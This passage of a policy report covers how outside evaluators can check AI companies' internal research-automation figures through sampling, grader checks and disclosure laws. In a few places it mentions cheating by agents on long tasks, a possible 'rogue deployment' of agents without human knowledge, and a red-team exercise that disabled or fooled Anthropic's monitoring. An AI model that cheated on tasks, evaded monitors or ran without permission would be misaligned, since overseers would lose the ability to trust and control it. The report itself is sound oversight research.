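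Sealed tasks can also test Larch's grading classifier, because the evaluator already knows which solutions are right. The evaluator could submit 50 finished solutions it knows are wrong and count how many the classifier rejects. If it rejected 40, its specificity would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The evaluator should submit the work through an ordinary staff account, so that Larch's systems treat it like any other request.

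But Larch's servers record the tasks as the model works on them, so the evaluator should assume that it can use each task only once unless it can confirm that Larch has deleted the records. Evaluators also have to protect the tasks from everyone else. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

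METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence on capabilities, which included four METR benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

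METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment. METR also found cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Its main conclusion was that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

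An exercise like this could supply the public half of a conversion for models that outsiders never see. If METR ran the same tasks on each company's internal model, it could also compare companies more fairly than their own figures allow. To complete the conversion, METR would need the same models' success rates on each company's own research, broken down by kind and length of task. The companies had no particular reason to provide those rates for the Frontier Risk Report, which had a different purpose. METR argues that evaluators should assess a company periodically, not just when it releases a model. Periodic assessment would also suit calibration, because staff change what they delegate between releases.

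Outsiders have also worked inside company systems. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Both tests show that a company can let outsiders use sensitive internal systems for weeks, though neither measured research ability.

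Government institutes are best known for testing models before release. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several kinds of task, including software and AI development. Such an institute would be well suited to keeping sealed tasks, because it doesn't depend on AI companies for money and could hold confidential figures from several of them. But testing a model before release gives it only the public half of a conversion, and it would need work records for the other half. METR says it already partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR has also released its testing software, Hawk, which at least one government unit can use, so a government institute and a private evaluator could run their tasks under the same conditions.

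### Drawing a sample of the daily work

Even internal tests that an evaluator has checked carefully may not resemble researchers' daily work. One alternative is a controlled trial that times people working with and without AI. METR (2026) said in its February update that it no longer trusts its own trials of this kind. Some software developers wouldn't take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Many also now run several agents at once, which makes the time for any one task hard to interpret. METR has been exploring ways to analyze coding agents' transcripts instead.

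A company's transcripts already contain the tasks its staff delegated, the help they gave and the finished work. An evaluator can check them by regrading a random sample. Suppose Larch has logs of 10,000 sessions from one quarter. The evaluator draws 200 at random and judges that 45% succeeded. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.069,

or about 7 points either way. The margin would be almost the same if Larch had a million sessions. To halve it, the evaluator would have to regrade 800.

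The evaluator can get a better estimate from the same 200 sessions by comparing its verdicts with those of Larch's classifier, which has graded all 10,000. Suppose the classifier passed 45% overall. In the sample, the evaluator rejects 16 sessions that the classifier passed and accepts four that it failed. That is a net 12 fewer passes in 200, or 6 points, so the estimated success rate is 39%. The margin of error falls to about 4 points because only the 20 disagreements add error.

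Success rates for each length of task are less precise than the overall rate. With Larch's mix, 80 of the 200 sessions would be in the longest group. At a success rate of 25%, the margin of error for that group is between 9 and 10 points. An evaluator who cares most about long tasks should sample more of them, then weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall rate.

A random sample can also uncover things a company didn't mention. If researchers had rescued 5% of the sessions that Larch counted as unaided, a sample of 200 would almost certainly include some. Even if they had rescued only 1%, the chance of finding at least one would be 87%.

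All of this requires the evaluator to sample from a complete list. Suppose Larch first removes 1,500 sessions as too sensitive, and only 10% of those succeeded. The success rate in the remaining 8,500 is 51%, so the evaluator will probably report about 51%. Increasing the sample to 2,000 would narrow the margin of error but not correct the bias. If Larch discloses how many sessions it removed, the evaluator can treat them like tasks with no known outcome and report a range, here 43.5% to 58.5%.

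The evaluator can check that the list is complete by comparing it with a record kept for another purpose. If the listed sessions account for only 90% of the computing that Larch's agents used in the quarter, the list omits the sessions that used the other 10%. METR already had access to suitable records in its autumn assessment at Anthropic, which used data on agents' computing costs, lines of code and pull requests, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

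Evaluators may struggle to judge specialised research code. In METR's small experiment with its own repository, outside contractors agreed with one another much less than the code's maintainers did. Larch's researchers could therefore do most of the regrading, if the evaluator chose who graded what and hid the author's name and the classifier's verdict. The evaluator could regrade a smaller number itself to check for favouritism.

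### Embedded evaluators since September

Sampling of this kind requires someone with regular access to a company's systems, and two companies have promised to allow such access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

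Anthropic carried out part of its pledge within about five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

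Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may challenge in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

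OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details within weeks. It had just fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI will learn less from interviews than from records. By December, OpenAI did not appear to have named any embedded assessors, and METR's team inside Anthropic did not appear to have published findings of its own.

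METR's team is large enough to sample work records. At half an hour per session, six people could regrade 200 sessions in less than 17 hours each. None of the excluded categories covers records of how researchers use agents, although some sessions will involve model architecture. Anthropic would have to remove those sessions from the sample or hide parts of them, and the evaluator should publish how many sessions this affected.

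### What redactions cost the public

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, according to McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat. It also had different terms. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them, and it heavily redacted METR's report of about 100 pages.

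Anthropic gave METR about 15 interviews and scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks, graded answers and the amount agents had spent on the tasks. It also provided figures on training efficiency and computing power. Thezvi quotes METR's acknowledgement that, in a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information because it was too sensitive to share even with METR.

The public received mostly conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the 80% is right, AI added between 0.24 and 1.6 times the old rate of progress. The public can't narrow that range because it can't see the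 evidence that might favor one end.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said the report was not transparent about the evidence. A German version of the text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

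The embedded evaluators have better terms, because Anthropic has to set the categories for redaction in advance. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. METR is free to publish findings about risks, incidents and practices, and a conversion rule doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The agreement would be stronger if it barred Anthropic from redacting success rates, sample sizes and error rates.

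### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donations fund it, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But companies give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. Three cover openly available Chinese models, but METR produced the other 12 in partnership with developers, so it relies on developers to keep inviting it back even though it doesn't need their money.

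Paid evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard Accenture seems not to meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, and acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access or reporting.

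Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas AI companies currently choose who assesses them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

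Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and makes it harder for the company to use one project to pressure METR on another. It also means fewer people at METR can check the team's conclusions.

For calibration, how the sample is chosen probably matters more than who pays the evaluator. A paid evaluator has little room to flatter the company if it draws its own random sample and publishes the counts. But even an unpaid evaluator could unintentionally mislead everyone by regrading 200 sessions that the company picked. A second evaluator could check whether the first was unusually lenient by regrading 50 of those 200 sessions, which would take about 25 hours.

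### What an evaluator has to publish

The public can interpret Larch's next public score only if an evaluator who has seen everything publishes the conversion itself. Announcing only that Larch's claims are accurate would be reassuring, but it would not help anyone interpret that score.

It could do so without printing Larch's internal scores, by publishing only the intercept, slope and scatter of the line fitted to Larch's six models. With those three numbers and the models' public scores, an outsider could predict the next model's internal score, with a range. Outsiders could also estimate the old models' internal scores, so this would not hide how good the models are. It would reveal nothing about the content of the tasks.

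To let others use and check the conversion, the evaluator should also publish:

- the exact models it covers, the dates, and the lowest and highest public scores
- the number of tasks or sessions in each broad group, who drew the sample, and how many the company excluded
- the harness and grader on each side, with the grader's error rates
- how often a second person agreed with the evaluator's verdicts
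- what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and which results depend on redacted evidence
- who paid, what else the company provided, and whether the company could veto or delay publication

METR has proposed some of these terms. The day before Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication is particularly important for a conversion. METR's May review was still useful after two months because its conclusion was so broad, but a conversion could go out of date within that time if staff started to delegate harder work.

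The evaluator should therefore state when its conversion stops applying, for instance when the company changes its harness or a new model scores well above the range the evaluator tested. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. An evaluator inside a company is well placed to check whether its conversion holds for new models. Before each new model's internal results come in, it could publish a prediction based on the public score, then report how far off the prediction was.

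## What do laws require now, and what could a disclosure rule add?

An outside evaluator can publish a way to convert a company's public scores into internal results only if the company grants access and allows publication. A law could require companies to do both. Several laws already cover companies' internal use of their models, but they deal with catastrophic risk. A company can obey them without publishing any figure that would help outsiders make that conversion.

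### California's SB 53

The most detailed of these laws is SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to:

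- publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of its models
- publish, with each new model it releases, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months

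The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The definition doesn't include faster AI research, so a company has to assess it only as a possible cause of such an incident.

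Larch could meet these duties and still tell outsiders very little. Suppose Larch decides to add extra safeguards to any model that succeeds on more than 50% of its internal research tasks. It could report that it had tested its new model, that the result was below the threshold, and that an outside evaluator had reviewed the test. That would probably satisfy the law, but outsiders would know only that the model had succeeded on between 0% and 50% of the tasks. The law's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but none of its duties requires a common format for results.

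A company must publish the report only when it releases a model. If only Larch's staff use a model, the law provides for a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain that summary through a records request, and the office's annual public reports will cover safety incidents, not these summaries. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, could therefore stay out of public view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that rules triggered by public release miss the risks of automated research because companies use their models internally first.

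A disclosure rule could still reuse parts of SB 53. The confidential channel already exists, and the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But honest figures can still mislead. If Larch reports 45% but has never checked its grader, the true rate could be 36%.

### New York, the EU and California's new auditors

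New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites clauses that require companies to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to file confidential quarterly summaries. As in California, the summaries cover risk, so companies have no evident duty to include success rates or the mix of tasks behind them.

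The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, comes a little closer. Charnock and colleagues point out that it requires companies to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing and evaluating other models. They also note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose. A company could therefore meet the code's requirement with a full table of tasks by kind and length, or with one sentence about coding and research assistance.

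METR (2025) has published a template for companies that follow the code, with sections on the rigour of model evaluations, independent external assessors and the contents of model reports. A company could add anchor results or a run record to its model report without a new kind of document.

California passed a law about AI evaluators, SB 813, in September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a press release from the California State Senate, but the agency has until January 2028 to develop its criteria. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

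No company has to hire one of these auditors. The main incentive is that an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Auditors must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and later report on their methods every year. These requirements could produce a recognised method for checking internal success rates, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the rates.

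### Federal review and the White House accord

A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the US government access to advanced models for a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. A month is long enough to run a substantial set of research tasks, but the order focuses on cybersecurity, and access to the model alone would supply only the public half of a conversion. Outsiders also could not check what the reviews included. In September, a group of AI policy advocates was still urging the White House to publish the review framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

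Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which covers more than release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

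The accord gives the outside auditor a narrow job. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas to monitor. An auditor could find that all of Larch's alarms work without looking at how often its agents complete research tasks.

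Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later write its steps into law. The companies could use those meetings to agree on shared anchor tasks or a common run record.

### What the published proposals ask for

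Several proposals go further than the laws. Chan and colleagues list 14 metrics for research automation and rate each on how feasible it would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. The table shows the five that would help most with calibration.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Use in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of research ability | High | Low | The public score, with time horizons where human times exist |
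| The same tests with AI alone, people alone, and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate | The effect of human help |
| Researchers' time by activity | Moderate | Low to moderate | Weights based on staff hours |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Part of the grader's error |
| Staff estimates of their productivity | High | Low | A rough check on claims about speed-up |

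Companies already publish the metrics that are easiest to collect and share. Metrics closer to daily work are harder to collect and more sensitive. For the defect metric, a company would randomly sample code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs, then record who reviewed each one, what was wrong with it and when someone noticed. If Larch sampled 200 pieces of work that its grader had passed and found serious defects in 40, about 20% of the passes were wrong, or more if some defects were still hidden. The sample would not show how much good work the grader had rejected.

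None of the 14 metrics pairs a public score with an internal result for the same model. Chan and colleagues didn't need that pairing, because they designed the metrics to track automation and its effects on oversight. But a government that adopted all 14 would still be unable to interpret the next public score, even though it would know a lot about how AI research was changing.

Charnock and colleagues come closest to asking for a link between public test scores and success on internal tasks. They want companies to publish scores for internally used models on a few public tests relevant to automating research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders have no other way to get these scores for a model they can't run. If the company also published the model's success rate on internal tasks, outsiders could add a data point to the line relating the two measures, but Charnock and colleagues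 don't ask for that rate.

It does ask which kinds of task the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The answers could be quite coarse, such as whether a company's models generally run without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the time horizons of the models' tasks, but ranked this below the kinds of task, the models' autonomy and the monitoring. That order makes sense for preventing accidents, but time horizons should rank near the top for calibration.

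Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that governments require developers to test for and report on four risks, one of which is automated research. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. At least one independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models, ask questions and publish a review, including whether it considered the redactions appropriate. The evaluator couldn't disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

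The most useful idea in the framework is a test of whether the public has enough information to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the company knows. Anthropic's own February report might have failed this test, since METR needed other evidence to accept its conclusion. The test applies to an overall level of risk, but a calibration rule could adapt it by requiring enough public data for an outsider to estimate the internal result to within, say, ten points.

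OpenAI's call for companies to track their progress publicly is less specific. A company could comply using only internal figures, as OpenAI largely does now. METR's autumn requests to developers cover the conditions evaluators work under, such as private interviews and prompt publication. An evaluator would need those conditions to produce a conversion, but the requests don't specify which scores to compare.

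### Six possible requirements

A disclosure rule designed to help outsiders calibrate claims could require developers to report the missing data through these channels. The table shows one possible version, in which "evaluator" means an outside evaluator with confidential access.

| Requirement | What it identifies | Who receives it | How often | What it might leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix, with success rates | How much of the gap comes from the length and kind of task | Public: broad groups. Evaluator: full table | Task lengths every three months, full public table six months late | A shift in research priorities, if the groups are narrow |
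| Anchor results | The effect of the company's setting, or of its code, on the same tasks | Public, task by task. Evaluator: anchors that are still secret | With each major model or change of harness | Nothing about the code if the tasks are public. Old methods if they are internal |
| Common-model scores | The shape of the conversion and its error | Public for released models. Evaluator for unreleased ones | Soon after each release | How strong the company's models are at its own work |
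| Run record | Whether two scores are comparable | Public: settings and limits. Evaluator: full logs | With every published score | Methods for managing long tasks, if the record is too detailed |
| Grader error | How many reported successes are real | Public, with counts | When the agent or grader changes, and at least every six months | Weak review practices |
| Audit sample | Whether the figures match daily work | Evaluator: the sessions. Public: counts and exclusions | Every six months | Code and plans, if the evaluator's security fails |

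Some of the items need to be tied to events because a quarterly report could miss a whole model. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that such changes may be frequent, which could tempt companies to rush their reports. For calibration, the trigger can simply be a new model, harness or grader, which takes less judgment to identify than a "significant" change in use.

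The audit sample needs deeper access than most current standards provide. Bodkin and colleagues review several of them. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents, but doesn't require access to the development process or the people in it. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether management processes exist. Neither standard would let an evaluator draw 200 research sessions at random. A scheme by Brundage and colleagues would come closer, because auditors at the top three of its four levels get deep access for months and can interview staff.

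A state could send the evaluator's data to a regulator instead. In California, the regulator would be the Office of Emergency Services, whose staff may have little experience grading machine-learning code. The office could hold the confidential tables while one of SB 813's auditors did the checking. Lawmakers would have to add this arrangement, because SB 813 creates the auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them.

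### Would a mandate help competitors?

Disclosing different details to different recipients answers much of the objection about trade secrets. A company can show an evaluator the code while the public sees only the number of successes. But deciding what counts as a trade secret is difficult. SB 53 lets companies redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe the redaction, give a reason and keep the full text for five years. Larch could argue that its success rates are themselves trade secrets, since a competitor would like to know them. A disclosure rule would therefore have to list the figures that no company may redact, including sample sizes, success rates and grader errors.

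Competitors can also learn from figures that reveal no method. If Larch reports that its agents' success at designing experiments has doubled, other companies know that this is achievable and may move staff and computing power to it. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that news of one company shifting a lot of computing power to internal use could push others to speed up. Reporting figures in broad groups reduces the problem, as does delaying publication. Charnock and colleagues propose giving sensitive details to auditors and regulators immediately and to the public later.

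Suppose Larch withholds an unreleased model's internal score for six months. Outsiders can still fit a line to the older models' scores, but they have no score, public or internal, for the model doing Larch's research. If research is speeding up, they will find out six months late. The evaluator should therefore see the score immediately and be free to tell the public if the delay is hiding a serious risk.

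A mandate also has an advantage over voluntary disclosure because each company sees the others' figures, whereas a company that publishes alone helps its rivals and gets nothing back. The companies might still all race harder, and those outside the rule's reach would see the figures without disclosing their own. National rules would reduce the number of uncovered companies in the United States but not abroad. Anthropic argues that Congress shouldn't override state laws on frontier AI unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. That framework doesn't ask for paired scores, so a federal law could meet its standard and still displace a state rule that requires them.

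### The cost for smaller companies

Charnock and colleagues don't estimate costs, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models and sets up its reporting. They think each later report would be fairly cheap for companies that already write system cards.

A rough calculation for Larch supports this. Checking the grader and the audit sessions twice a year, at the sample sizes suggested earlier, would take about a quarter of one person's working year, or 450 hours. Twenty anchors require 800 runs for each model. If Larch releases four models a year and each run costs $500, the runs would cost $1.6 million a year. A company with annual revenue at SB 53's threshold of $500 million would spend about 0.3% of it on these runs, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend almost a third.

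A size threshold could exempt the start-up, but revenue alone is a poor measure. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue that spends $2 billion a year on research, much of it on agents, wouldn't be a large developer under SB 53, so it wouldn't have to publish risk assessments or send quarterly summaries about internal use. Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory, because the framework applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A rule about automated research should use a similar test, since a company can automate a lot of research before it earns much revenue.

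### A reason not to measure

A poorly designed disclosure rule could leave outsiders with less information than before. Suppose Larch is considering a 100-hour check of its grader, and suspects that the check would cut its headline success rate from 45% to 36%. If the law requires companies to publish any such check they run, Larch can save time and avoid embarrassment by skipping the check. SB 53 contains a mild form of this incentive, because the quarterly duty covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A company's framework must describe how it assesses that risk, which limits the loophole, but the company decides how detailed each assessment is.

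Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosures about governance carry this danger. They suggest outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, which might make companies more willing to look for problems. This would help evaluators, but the public would be unable to use the findings.

A duty to measure would address the incentive more directly. Every six months, the law could require each covered company to let an evaluator draw a sample of a set size, have people grade it, and publish the counts whatever they are. Larch would then gain nothing by staying ignorant. A company that couldn't produce a figure would have to explain why in public, and repeated failures could count as violations.

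Even then, companies could try to push the result up or down. A high success rate is good advertising, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies would have a much stronger motive to understate it if the law attached consequences to the figure. If costly security duties began at a 50% success rate on long tasks and Larch's agents were at 48%, Larch would have a reason to adopt a stricter grader or give its agents harder work.

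Bodkin and colleagues raise the opposite concern about current metrics, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation figures would trigger limits, so the figures may rise without anyone having to act. Both concerns are reasonable, and a rule probably can't address both with the same number. Companies are more likely to report calibration figures honestly if the figures have no automatic consequences. Regulators could still consider them alongside other evidence when judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

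### Keeping the standard up to date

A law that named particular tests would soon require companies to report useless figures. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro but note that both may be approaching saturation for the most capable models. Suppose two of Larch's models score 96% and 98% on a required set of 100 tasks. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the scores would not show a large gap between the models, even if they succeeded on 45% and 60% of Larch's internal tasks. Companies would still have to run the test, and might train their models for it because the law had made it important.

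Fixed definitions can fail in the same way. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it tracks the abstract risk behind it. But without concrete definitions, each company could choose its own, and Chan and colleagues expect that comparing figures across companies would then be misleading.

A disclosure rule could put its purpose in the law and the details in a standard that an agency can revise. The law would require companies to publish enough for outsiders to predict internal results within a stated margin. The standard would name the current tests, task-length groups and categories of work. Every version of the standard could require companies to report certain items, including the number of tasks, successes and exclusions, and the grader's error rates.

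The agency could check whether the standard still works by asking outsiders to predict each new model's internal result in advance, with a 95% range. If the method is sound and the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance of at least one miss in five predictions, so a single miss would mean little. Two or more misses would be a good reason to revise the standard, since the chance of that is about 2%. The agency should also revise it if the ranges become too wide to be useful. Counting misses would not reveal this problem, because a range from 10% to 90% would rarely miss.

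Existing laws and proposals contain parts of this arrangement. SB 813 requires the state agency to review its criteria regularly and to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will make annual recommendations from 2027, but only on which models and developers the law should cover. Anthropic suggests reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year and giving an agency broader powers to keep its guidance current, with safeguards against overreach.

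These schedules may be too slow. SB 813's deadline for criteria is almost 16 months after the governor signed the law. Kwa, West and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks doubled every 143 days. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold by the deadline and roughly sixfold between annual reviews. The standard should therefore include triggers for earlier changes. For example, the agency could replace a required test once a leading model passes 90% of it, or split the group of longest tasks once it contains more than a third of a company's tasks.

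The companies' engineers will know best which tests have stopped being informative, so the agency will need their advice. But the companies also have an interest in tests that are inexpensive or make their systems look good. To limit their influence, the agency could publish the reasons for each change and let outside evaluators make the final decision on which tasks serve as anchors.
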